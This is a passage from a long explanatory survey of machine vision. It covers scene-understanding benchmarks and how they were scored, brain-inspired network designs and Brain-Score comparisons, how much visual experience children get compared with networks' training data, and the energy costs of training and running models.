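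Re-examining images with tools did little to correct mistakes about depth. Across the four models, total mistakes fell from 944 to 759, but mistakes from reading an overlap in the picture as a real alignment in space fell only from 102 to 101. In one photograph, a light bulb hangs above and behind a bald man. In a single call, Opus 5 correctly answered that the bulb would fall behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's position, drew a vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would land on his head, after dismissing the possibility that it was half a metre behind him. A flat picture contains some evidence about depth, such as shadows and relative sizes, but a position measured in the picture is still two-dimensional, however much the picture is enlarged.

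These results suggest that the single-call scores understate what some models can do in practice. But they don't isolate the value of looking, because Claude Code also made its models think much longer, using over 42,000 tokens per question. Many users would find that too slow or expensive for a question a person can answer in a few seconds.

### Thinking longer and training better

Between its lowest and highest settings for reasoning effort, Astra's scores rose by about 11 points overall, and by 8 to 16 points depending on the type of question. Claude Opus 5.5 gained about 6 points overall and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 3, though they offered fewer settings. Guo and colleagues conclude that extra thinking gives only modest improvements, which slightly understates Astra's gain.

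The gains were uneven. Astra scored 14 points lower at working out past events when its setting was raised one level above "high". This category has only 50 questions, so the drop amounts to seven questions and could partly be chance. But for all three models, the highest setting often wasn't the best for a given type of question.

A plausible reason for the limited gains is that longer thinking can't recover a frame the model never received or a detail the encoder removed. After a single call, the model can only return to the same lists of numbers, compare them and find things it missed. In mathematics, by contrast, the whole problem is usually in the text, and a model can check its own steps.

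Newer models improved much more, at least in some families:

| Family | Successive versions and scores |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Sol | GPT-5.6: 30.0%; GPT-6: 31.2%; GPT-6.1: 46.6% |
| Claude Opus | 4.8: 23.5%; 5: 30.5%; 5.5: 44.6% |
| Gemini Flash | 3.5: 32.6%; 3.6: 31.9%; 3.7: 39.8%; 3.8: 41.6% |
| Muse Spark | 1.2: 24.5%; 1.3: 37.4% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 3 or 4 points, so GPT-6 Sol was not clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the jump to GPT-6.1 Sol is far too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 while using about half as many thinking tokens, so longer thinking can't explain its improvement.

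The scores alone don't show what caused the improvement. The companies could have used better encoders, larger models or more training on pictures and video. They might also have trained on similar questions, which would make part of the improvement specific to this kind of test. A new version doesn't always help, since OpenAI's smaller Luna model went from 21.6% to 21.0% between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

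New versions of the models gained 13 to 15 points in a single step, though they were broadly the same kind of model as before. This suggests that scene understanding is not beyond current methods, although the results for extra thinking, taken alone, might suggest that it is. Models would need several more steps of that size to reach people's 93.1%, and later steps may be harder.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra in November 2026, after this comparison. The launch charts that thezvi lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* mainly cover areas such as science, coding and office work. Judging by their names, none appears to test everyday scenes, and thezvi describes the charts as somewhat selected to make the models look good. They therefore don't help much in determining whether the rise from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol has continued.

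### Getting easy questions right every time

Google DeepMind's test, released in November 2026, gives much more favourable results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions, some with pictures and some with only text. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

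The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency, so they grouped the questions into families of four closely related ones and measured how often a model got every answer in a family right. By this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once was about 80 points higher than the rate of succeeding every time.

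Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, its chance of being right four times in a row is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.885

or 88.5%. So the lower figure doesn't necessarily reveal a separate defect. It shows what an error rate of a few percent means for someone who relies on a model repeatedly. A household robot that judged correctly 97% of the time whether a pan was hot would be wrong about three times in every hundred.

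Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. For example, a model that gets 97% of the 544 questions right makes about 16 mistakes, and about 12 of those would be visual if it followed this pattern. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols, which fits the results from Humanity's Sixth Sense.

The best models score about 97% and 54% on the two tests, which measure different skills. Counting mugs requires a model to find what is in plain view, and many of DeepMind's questions have no picture at all. Humanity's Sixth Sense uses long videos, with questions about motives, hidden objects and positions in space. Models may be close to people on simple questions about clear pictures but still far behind on scenes that need some interpretation.

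### Who sets the questions and who marks them

As with WorldVQA, the scores on these tests depend partly on how the teams chose their questions. DeepMind's team chose questions that it would be surprising for a model to get wrong, a criterion it calls "Shock Value". Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to send in everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so future versions may lean even more towards questions that models fail.

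The questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense were selected differently. The published rules for accepting a question don't mention whether models fail it, although the writers may have had models' known weaknesses in mind. A question was dropped if reviewers couldn't agree about what the scene implied, which raises the human score. The human score of 93.1% therefore measures how well people do on questions that other people found clear, and people would probably agree less about scenes chosen at random.

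Some of the surviving reference answers are debatable. When asked who was paying the least attention in a meeting, Astra picked a man looking at the camera, while the reference answer was a woman looking down, who might have been reading the agenda. Guo and colleagues accept that their questions about people's thoughts measure agreement with the annotators, not what the people shown were really thinking. But doubtful reference answers are unlikely to explain most of the gap of nearly 40 points, because the twenty people tested gave the reference answer 93.1% of the time.

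The marking looks more solid. Claude Opus 5 marked the answers to Humanity's Sixth Sense by comparing them with the reference answers, without seeing the pictures. When the team had models from OpenAI and Google mark five models' answers again, each pair of markers agreed on more than 95% of them. Astra's score ranged from 50.8% to 54.2% depending on the marker, but the order of the five models stayed the same. Opus 5 showed no sign of favouring its own answers. These checks don't test the reference answers, which all three markers had to treat as correct. BabyVision's answers were easier to mark because they were short, and its marker, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, agreed with human markers every time.

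All three tests come at least partly from companies with something to gain. Scale AI sells training data and evaluations, so it benefits if customers believe their models have a weakness that better data could fix. Its partner, Elorian, is a visual AI start-up. Several of BabyVision's authors work for Alibaba, Moonshot AI or StepFun, whose models were in the comparison, though Google's model won easily. DeepMind's test included Google's own models. The best protection against bias is to let outsiders inspect the questions. Scale AI has a public page for its dataset, and the BabyVision team has released its questions and code. DeepMind has published only about 20% of its questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest but also harder for anyone else to check them.

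## Whether likeness to the brain makes machine vision better

People still understand whole scenes much better than machines do, so machines might improve if engineers made them more like brains. The history of vision networks provides some evidence. Engineers based the early ones on findings about the visual cortex and later removed many of the borrowed features to see the effect.

### From a cat's cortex to convolution

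In 1962 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex, or V1, of cats. A simple cell responds to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. A complex cell responds to an edge at its preferred angle anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that complex cells get their signals from groups of simple cells, and that the cortex builds more complicated features stage by stage.

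Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese engineer, used this arrangement in a 1980 network called the neocognitron. It alternates layers of S-cells, which detect a pattern, with layers of C-cells, which keep responding if the pattern moves a little. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the conceptual precursor of modern convolutional networks.

In the edge filter example from the start of this account, each S-cell corresponds to one position of the filter, and the four positions gave 0, 240, 0 and 240. If the bright strip grows one column wider to the left, all four positions give 240. A C-cell that passes on the largest of the four values gives 240 both times, so later layers get the same signal although the edge has moved.

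Fukushima didn't train his network with backpropagation. In 1989, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network that read handwritten postcodes. The network kept the layers, small filters and tolerance for shifts, but left out most of what neuroscientists knew about the cortex, including its spikes, many types of cell and feedback connections.

### Taking convolution out

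The vision transformer mostly drops convolution's assumption that nearby pixels belong together, though it still applies the same matrices to every patch.

This was a disadvantage when there was little data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the transformers scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. To find out how much data would make up the difference, they trained both kinds on random samples from a Google collection of 303 million pictures. A small transformer did much worse than a 50-layer convolutional network that ran at about the same speed when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more.

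The trained transformers partly learned the local processing that the team had removed. In the early layers, some of the attention reached across the whole picture, but some stayed close to each patch, much as a convolutional filter does. This local attention decreased when the team put a convolutional network in front of the transformer, which suggests that it was doing a similar job to convolution.

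In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) removed attention as well. Their network stores a picture as a table, with a row for each patch and a column for each feature. Every layer first multiplies the columns by learned matrices, which mixes information between patches. It then multiplies the rows by other learned matrices, which mixes the features within each patch. Each step applies a simple nonlinear function between its matrices. This is close to the plain design of the digit reader described earlier, though the network still shares weights across patches, as convolution does.

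These are ImageNet scores that Tolstikhin and colleagues list for networks trained on different numbers of pictures:

| Training pictures | Best convolutional network | Vision transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 86.5% | 79.7% | 76.4% |
| 14 million | 85.4% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| 300 million | 89.2% | 88.6% | 87.9% |

The comparison is rough because the networks in each column differ in size and training method, which is also why the convolutional score dips in the middle row. But the gap between the Mixer and the best convolutional network shrinks from about 10 points to just over one. Most of the benefit of convolution disappears once a network trains on 14 million pictures.

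The team also tested what happens when convolution's assumption is false. They shuffled the patches and the pixels inside each patch, in the same way for every picture, and trained new networks on the shuffled pictures. The Mixer did exactly as well as on normal pictures, because nothing in its design depends on which patches are neighbours, but a convolutional network did significantly worse. When the team shuffled pixels across the whole picture, the Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45% and the convolutional network's by about 75%.

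A convolutional network has the highest score in every row of the table. This gives little support to the conclusion, reached by many researchers, that convolution helps small networks but holds back large ones. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reported that well-designed convolutional networks matched or outperformed transformers of similar size after training on a large collection of images.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, extended the comparison to about four billion pictures. Their best convolutional network took about 110,000 core-hours to train on Google's TPUv4 chips and reached 90.4% on ImageNet. They estimated that a vision transformer that scored 90.2% would have needed about 120,000 core-hours on the same chips, and one that scored 90.45% about 280,000. These figures make it hard to argue that convolution is a handicap, but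 they don't prove that it is more efficient, because the network was designed for those chips and runs less well on others.

Smith and colleagues regard their result as support for Sutton's bitter lesson, because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result also suggests that borrowing from biology mainly reduces the data needed, which matters less as the number of pictures grows. Transformers still have a practical advantage because the same components can process both pictures and text.

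### Resemblance that nobody designed

Engineers can also make a network brain-like without trying to. In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared trained networks with neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the ventral stream. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures similarly to real neurons. A network trained only to recognise objects even predicted the neurons' responses better than one trained directly to predict them.

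The recognition network had not been trained on brain recordings. Brains and networks seemed to have arrived at similar solutions because they faced a similar problem. If that were generally true, vision and likeness to the brain would improve together, and engineers could get both by training for accuracy.

Researchers now usually measure the match with Brain-Score, a public set of tests. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe the procedure for IT roughly as follows:

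1. Show monkeys 2,560 pictures and record the responses at 168 electrodes in IT.
2. Run the same pictures through the network and record the activity of the units in one layer.
3. Using 90% of the pictures, fit a weighted sum of those units that predicts the response at each electrode.
4. Predict the responses to the remaining 10% and correlate the predictions with the real responses. Do this ten times with different splits.
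5. Divide by the highest score that the noise in the recordings would allow.

If the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the real responses, and the neurons are so noisy that even a perfect model would reach only 0.8, the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Brain-Score separately tests behaviour by checking whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do.

### What a high score means

The third step makes it much easier for the network to score well. A layer can have thousands of units, and the fitting procedure finds whatever combination of them best predicts a neuron's response. A high score therefore shows that the layer contains the right information, but the network may use that information quite differently from the brain.

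Gokce and Schrimpf found that some convolutional networks scored high for similarity to the brain before any training, when their weights were random and they couldn't recognise anything. The layout of a convolutional network evidently accounts for part of the match. This gives some support to Hubel and Wiesel's picture of the cortex, but it also means that a high score is weak evidence that training has made a network see as the brain does.

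Even language models trained only on text can be used to predict how the brain responds to photographs. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had looked at photographs of everyday scenes. They gave these models written descriptions of 906 of the photographs, then tried to predict the scans from the models' internal numbers. In brain areas that respond especially to faces, bodies or places, predictions based on the best descriptions were almost as accurate as those from networks that had processed the photographs themselves.

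The text-only model's success is understandable, because a description usually mentions any people or places in the picture, and multimodal models given the photographs had written the best descriptions. But a text-only model does no visual processing that could resemble the brain's, so its success shows that a score of this kind can come from information about what is in a picture, without any similarity in how the brain and the model got that information.

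### More accurate, less like the brain

For several years, networks that were better at ImageNet also predicted the activity of neurons better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that this relationship had reversed. The study compared 135 networks with recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. One network scored 84.9% on ImageNet but predicted the neurons' activity no better than another that scored 74.3%.

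Each monkey had seen only 14 pictures but had looked at many points in each one, so the team could map which parts excited the neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to surroundings associated with faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background instead. The small number of pictures is a weakness of the study. The neurons also came from areas chosen because they respond to faces, and sorting images into ImageNet's categories does not specifically require a network to learn about faces.

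The 2025 paper found the same reversal in more data. On Brain-Score, the match with IT improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, even the best-matching networks matched IT less well as accuracy rose. In a separate comparison using corrected ImageNet labels, 111 networks performed about as well as people and four performed better. One of the four, EVA-02, predicted IT neurons only as well as a small network from 2019. Similar reversals appeared on harder versions of ImageNet, so the cause is probably not just that networks have learned ImageNet's quirks.

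Linsley and colleagues compared networks that other people had built, which differed in size, data and training method all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf instead trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. They fitted these formulas for the match with neurons and with behaviour:

neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

S is the score, with 1 as a perfect match, and C is training compute in units of 10^13 operations. Under the first formula, no amount of compute will raise the neural score above 0.48. The second formula has no such limit, but each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 13% of the remaining gap to a perfect match, so halving the gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute. Saying that scaling will make networks behave like people is therefore misleading, even if the formula holds far beyond the networks the team trained.

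Gokce and Schrimpf found that the neural scores levelled off, whereas Linsley and colleagues found that they declined. This may be because Gokce and Schrimpf trained most of their networks on ImageNet or a collection of similar size, and left out the enormous web collections used to train many of the most accurate networks. What a network trains on may matter more than its size. Baghel and colleagues report that Conwell and colleagues compared many networks with human brain scans in 2024 and found that convolutional networks and transformers matched the ventral stream about equally when they had the same training, and that the choice of training pictures made more difference than the design.

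Baghel and colleagues tested how well each layer of convolutional networks and transformers predicted EEG recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of ten people. The early and middle layers of both kinds of network predicted the recordings about equally well. The last layers of the convolutional networks did much worse, while the last layers of the transformers did almost as well as their best layers. One of the convolutional networks, CORnet-S, has parts that its designers named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, but its "IT" did as badly as the last layers of the other convolutional networks.

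The study included only two transformers, so it can't settle which design is more brain-like. A convolutional network's final layers may also fit the recordings poorly because they keep only what they need to distinguish ImageNet's categories. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a network's likeness to the brain by its design, because the final layers of the network with parts named after the brain matched the brain less well than those of designs adapted from language processing.

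Networks have kept getting better at recognising objects while their match with the brain stayed flat or declined, so a closer match can't be necessary for that kind of progress. It might still help in unfamiliar conditions, where people have kept more of an advantage over networks. To find out, researchers would need to make a network more like the brain and see whether it improves.

### Putting biology back

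In 2020, Joel Dapello and colleagues placed a simulation of V1 in front of ordinary convolutional networks and reported that this made them more robust to altered pictures. The network at the turning point in the Brain-Score data, where the match with IT was best, combined such a front end with recurrent connections. But its accuracy on ImageNet was only about 70%, and many ordinary networks now do much better.

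Feedback connections might help with illusory contours, which are edges that people see where none are drawn. If two sets of parallel lines meet slightly out of step, people see a boundary between them. Researchers used this effect to hide handwritten digits and found that most of the 109 networks they tested did little better than guessing. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with four stages modelled on V1, V2, V4 and IT, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. It recognised the hidden digits notably more often than the leading alternatives.

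It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from copying the cortex, because the team also trained the network to find edges and gave it filters of several sizes, which engineers might have tried without knowing any neuroscience. The pictures were also simple, showing only digits and clothing. Seeing an edge that isn't there is useful when an object is partly hidden, but the experiment did not test whether the network was better at recognising partly hidden objects in photographs.

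The best-measured gain comes from imitating eye movements. People see sharply only in the centre of their view, so they glance at a scene and then look directly at the parts that matter. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, built a system called AdaptiveNN that does something similar:

1. It processes a shrunken copy of the whole picture to get a rough impression.
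2. A small network chooses where to look next and estimates how much another look would help.
3. If the expected benefit is above a set threshold, a larger network examines that part in detail and adds what it finds to a running summary.
4. The system repeats the second and third steps until another look no longer seems worthwhile, then gives its answer.

Backpropagation alone can't train the choice of where to look, so the team also used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how much each look reduced the loss. On ImageNet, AdaptiveNN matched a vision transformer's accuracy of 81.6% while cutting the computation per picture from 15.5 billion operations to 2.86 billion, a 5.4-fold reduction. The reduction was 3.6-fold for a convolutional network with 79.1% accuracy, and it reached 28-fold for recognising road signs in street scenes, where the sign may occupy a tiny part of the picture.

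These savings are large, but accuracy stays the same. A robot or a phone with limited power might benefit a great deal, and the money saved could pay for a larger network. AdaptiveNN also copies a strategy rather than neural biology. The large network that examines each part can be an ordinary transformer, and the idea could have come from simply watching people look around.

Biological designs may do poorly in these comparisons partly because of the available hardware. Linsley and colleagues point out that recurrence and feedback are awkward to run on graphics chips, so researchers have mostly tested them in small networks. Comparing a small brain-like network with a huge transformer isn't a fair test of the biological design. But Linsley and colleagues also accept that a less constrained network might learn the same strategies by itself if it had the right data and training goal. They would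 therefore like researchers to train large networks on something closer to what animals experience, as well as develop more designs with biological parts.

### Learning from human judgements

Another approach is to leave the network's design alone and use people to guide its training. Linsley and colleagues tried this in their 2023 study with data from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a picture that help to identify an object. For about 200,000 ImageNet pictures, the researchers compared the players' marks with a map of the pixels that most affected the network's answer. They then added a penalty to the loss for any difference between the two:

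loss = recognition error + λ × (difference between the maps)

The constant λ sets how much the human marks count. In all three sets of recordings, the six networks trained this way predicted neurons' activity significantly better than the best ordinary network, even though their training used no brain data. This suggests that the ordinary networks' poor match came more from their training than from their design. But the aim was to gain likeness without losing accuracy, and a better model of a monkey's neurons isn't necessarily better at vision tasks.

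In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues came closer to showing a benefit for machine vision. They trained one network to imitate people's judgements of which pictures are most alike, used it to produce many more such judgements, and fine-tuned other large vision networks on them. The fine-tuned networks' judgements matched people's more closely, and the team reported that these networks also learned better from a few examples and performed better on unfamiliar pictures.

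If that benefit holds up in larger and newer models, engineers will have a good reason to make networks more human-like. The benefit would be only weak evidence that engineers need neuroscience, though, because the networks learned from people's judgements of similarity, which are training data like CLIP's captions, rather than from measurements of their brains.

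## How much experience machines and children need in order to see

Critics of deep learning often object that networks match people only after training on far more pictures than a child ever sees. We can check this with arithmetic, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as a picture.

### A child's first four years in pictures

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that a young child is awake for 4,000 hours a year. That makes 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, by the fourth birthday.

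Eyes jump from point to point, and each brief pause between jumps is called a fixation. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) estimate that children of about five make 2.56 fixations per second. At that rate, a four-year-old has made about 147 million. A camera running at 30 frames per second would have recorded 1.7 billion frames in the same time.

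The table compares these counts with SWAG, a network from 2022 that trained on 3.6 billion pictures:

| A new picture counts | Child by age four | SWAG's pictures for each one of the child's |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 0.96 million | 3,750 |
| Every second | 58 million | 63 |
| Every fixation | 147 million | 24 |
| Every video frame | 1.7 billion | 2 |

The critics are right about SWAG by any of these counts, but the ratio could be two or several thousand, depending on the count. They are mostly wrong about networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, since a four-year-old has seen more than that by every count except the first. Networks also go through their pictures repeatedly. SWAG went through its pictures twice, and a typical ImageNet network might go through its own 90 times, for a total of 115 million pictures including repeats.

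None of these units is clearly right. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and toddlers keep seeing the same few cups and chairs. But seeing one cup from hundreds of angles may teach a child something that hundreds of photographs of different cups would not.

LeCun counts bytes instead. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and he has at different times assumed that each fibre carries one or ten bytes per second. By age four, that comes to between 10^14 and 10^15 bytes. SWAG's pictures, at 224 pixels on a side, hold about 5 × 10^14 bytes. By this measure the child and the network have received similar amounts of data, and we can't say which has received more.

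### Distorted pictures at different ages

Huber and colleagues tested whether people cope with poor pictures because they have had a lifetime of practice. If so, young children should be much worse at it than adults. The team showed each picture for 0.3 seconds to 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, who then pointed to one of 16 icons. In one experiment, up to 35% of the pixels were randomly black or white. In another, the pictures were smeared.

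The 4-to-6-year-olds named fewer pictures correctly than adults, even without distortion. But as the distortion increased, their accuracy fell by nearly the same proportion as the adults'. Part of the remaining difference came from particular objects. The youngest children recognised cars and aeroplanes almost as well as adults, but got only 36% of the undistorted clocks right, compared with 97% for adults.

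The youngest group also did better on distorted pictures than two networks trained on ImageNet alone. SWAG did about as well as the 13-to-15-year-olds, scoring roughly 65% on the moderately and heavily distorted pictures. But it had processed 7.2 billion pictures, including repeats, while the teenagers had seen about 780 million, even if every fixation is counted as a picture.

The critics' case is weaker for one network, BiT-M, which trained on 14 million pictures and handled distorted images about as well as a six- or seven-year-old. A child that age has also seen about 14 million pictures, if we count a new one roughly every nine seconds. However, BiT-M went through its pictures 30 times. Huber and colleagues suggest that children may get some repetition too, because the brain could create extra training material from memories during sleep.

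The comparison somewhat favours people, because the team used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies. The children were at least four years old, so they could already have become robust through experience. The result mainly counts against the idea that robustness builds up slowly throughout childhood.

A later study by Vlad Ayzenberg and colleagues tested slightly younger children, aged three to five. According to Temple University (2025), the children outperformed the best available vision models, except for some that had trained on more visual experience than a person could ever have.

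### Learning words from a head camera

In these comparisons, the child and the machine learn from different things. Researchers can remove that difference by training networks on video from cameras that children wear on their heads. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours but provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

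One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. If people often say "ball" while a ball is in view, the numbers for the word come to resemble those for pictures of balls.

To test the system, the team gave it a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. These were the results, along with those for CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned pictures:

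| Test pictures | Child's video | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Frames from the same child's life, 22 concepts | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| New objects on a white background, 64 concepts | 34.7% | 99.4% |

When the researchers randomly reassigned the utterances to different frames before training, the score on the child's own frames dropped to 26.7%. The network had therefore learned from what people said about the things in view. Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that today's models can generalise from less input than they get. That is optimistic for this network, which scored low on new objects and had learned much more about one child's surroundings than about objects in general.

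More video helps, but so far mainly when the network's vision has already been trained on other images. Frank and colleagues used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, about seven months of waking life in total. They kept the vision encoder fixed and trained only the part that connects pictures with words. With an encoder trained on 1.7 billion internet pictures, the system scored 81.6% on a similar test of new objects. Encoders trained on the children's video scored far lower, whatever the amount of data. They also did worse on test pictures from children's cameras, so unfamiliar-looking test photographs can't explain the difference.

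Only about 10% of the frames showed something the speaker was referring to at that moment. When Frank and colleagues trained the best system on these frames alone, its score rose to 88.8%. Toddlers are sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, which may help them pick out the useful moments.

The systems also began learning from small amounts of video and improved more gradually than children. One-year-olds know few of the tested words, even though they have been awake for longer than the total length of the video. They then learn very quickly during their second year. Because children seem to become more efficient learners, a single ratio of the pictures seen by machines and children would not capture this difference.

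Bowers, who criticised deep networks as models of human vision, also objects to comparing these systems with children, because the networks usually process their training data many times and in shuffled order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) answers part of this objection with a network that learned words from a single pass through the video in its original order.

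### From a million years to a few

Emin Orhan, then at New York University, estimated how much more video a network would need to recognise objects as well as a person. The estimate was a million to a billion years in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) and 20,000 hours in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023).

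The first estimate increased only the amount of video. The second also increased the size of the network and the sharpness of its pictures. Orhan trained 78 networks on up to about 5,000 hours of video, then fitted a formula of this form:

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of weights, r is the number of pixels per picture, and the a's and b's are fitted constants. Accuracy grows only with the logarithm of each quantity, so adding video alone soon brings little improvement. Increasing all three together multiplies the gains. When Orhan increased only the video for a small network, the new data still gave an estimate of one million to 100 million years of video.

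The best network Orhan trained had a top-5 accuracy of 71.4% on ImageNet after fine-tuning on 2% of its labelled pictures. For a network with four times as much video and four times as many weights and pixels, the formula predicts 93.6%, which is above the 90% Orhan took as the lower limit of human performance. With about half as many labelled pictures, the prediction falls to 83.5%, below that limit.

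Nobody trained the larger network for this study. The formula also has no upper limit, so at a large enough scale it would predict more than 100%. Most of the video came from adults' cameras, and only about 10% came from children's.

Orhan's conversion of 20,000 hours into 2.3 years is also generous, because it counts all 24 hours of each day. At 4,000 waking hours a year, 20,000 hours would take five years. For distorted pictures, the projection requires about 124,000 hours, or 31 years at the same rate, and still falls just short of the human score. Huber's youngest participants were already robust to distortion at about five years old. So even if the projection is right, a childhood's worth of video might be enough for ordinary object recognition but would leave a large gap on distorted pictures.

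### Evolution or better data

A child may need less data than a machine because evolution has already provided some of the ability to see. Henry's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* describes a study in which researchers scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds while the babies looked at pictures from 12 categories, such as animals and trees. The researchers could predict the category from the babies' brain activity. This is very early, but two-month-olds have already been awake for several hundred hours, so they could have learned some of this ability. As Zador argued, the genome also has room only for short rules, so babies can't inherit a stock of stored pictures.

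The other possibility is that a child's experience teaches more per hour than photographs do. Things move, the child has two eyes, and touching a cup reveals which parts belong together. The order of these experiences may also help. What infants see changes slowly at first and faster as they grow, and Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* reports that training networks in that order improved their later recognition.

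If children's video were simply better data, though, Frank's encoders should have learned well from it. Perhaps they were using the wrong method. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much more out of 868 hours of similar video by changing what the network had to predict:

1. Take two frames less than half a second apart.
2. Show the network all of the first frame and a random 10% of the patches in the second.
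3. Train it to predict the rest of the second frame.

The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly reveal what has moved. After training, the researchers can find the edges of an object by pretending that one patch of it has moved. The network predicts that the rest of the object will move too, and the pixels that move together form the object.

This network could compete with systems trained on labelled data at tracking motion and marking out objects. It was also right more than 90% of the time about which of two points was farther away, though it had two views of each scene and some of its competitors had only one. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most of the tests.

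Aw and colleagues conclude that scale is enough when data are abundant, but that built-in structure is the right choice when data are limited. Their design supports a middle position, since people supplied the prediction task and the object-finding procedure, and the network learned everything else from video. Built-in structure does not always help much, however. *Objects Before Words* (2026) gave a word-learning network candidate objects instead of whole frames, and the network scored only 2.6 percentage points higher than the 2024 system.

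Aw's network doesn't name objects, and the study compared it with other machines, not with children. The results show that some of the apparent need for data came from the training method, at least for motion, depth and object boundaries. They don't show whether the same is true of recognising and naming objects.

### The energy bill

At the adult figure of 20 watts, a brain uses about 700 kilowatt-hours in four years, though a young child's may differ somewhat. The convolutional network that reached 90.4% on ImageNet took about 110,000 core-hours to train. It ran on two-core chips that each draw roughly 200 watts, so training used about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, or 16 times as much as the brain, before counting cooling.

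Training large language models takes far more energy. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights, on chips rated at 700 watts. That is up to 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, or about what 6,000 human brains use in 20 years. Leading companies rarely publish such figures for their newest models.

Running a trained network can take little energy. In the 150 milliseconds that people need to spot an animal, the whole brain uses about 3 joules, though it is also doing much more than looking at one picture. The small vision transformer described at the start needs about 35 billion operations per picture, counting both additions and multiplications. An Nvidia H100 chip working at a third of its top speed would use less than a tenth of a joule to do this. On the same assumptions, ViT-22B would need roughly 25 joules, so some networks would use less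 energy than the brain and others more.

Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, the energy a human brain uses in 43 seconds. Reasoning at length or examining a video repeatedly uses more energy.

The training comparison also leaves out two things that favour machines. Every child has to learn to see from the beginning, whereas a company can copy a trained network as often as it likes. Shared among 100 million users, Llama's training comes to about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per user. The brain's 700 kilowatt-hours also don't include the energy used in evolving it.

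### When inefficiency is fatal

If a system needs ten times as much data or energy as a person, its builders can often pay for the extra. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity used to train Llama would cost about $2 million, which a large company can easily afford. Video isn't necessarily scarce either. If 10,000 people wore cameras for ten hours a day, they would record 100,000 hours of video daily, more than six children together see by the age of four.

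But steeply growing needs for compute or data can put a goal out of reach. By Zhai's formula for ImageNet, halving the removable error five times would take roughly 20,000 times as much compute. Orhan's first estimate is a more extreme example, since no one could obtain a million years of video for each attempt. Such calculations can't rule out a route by themselves, though, because they assume a particular way of scaling, and his second estimate shows that a better one can change the answer enormously.

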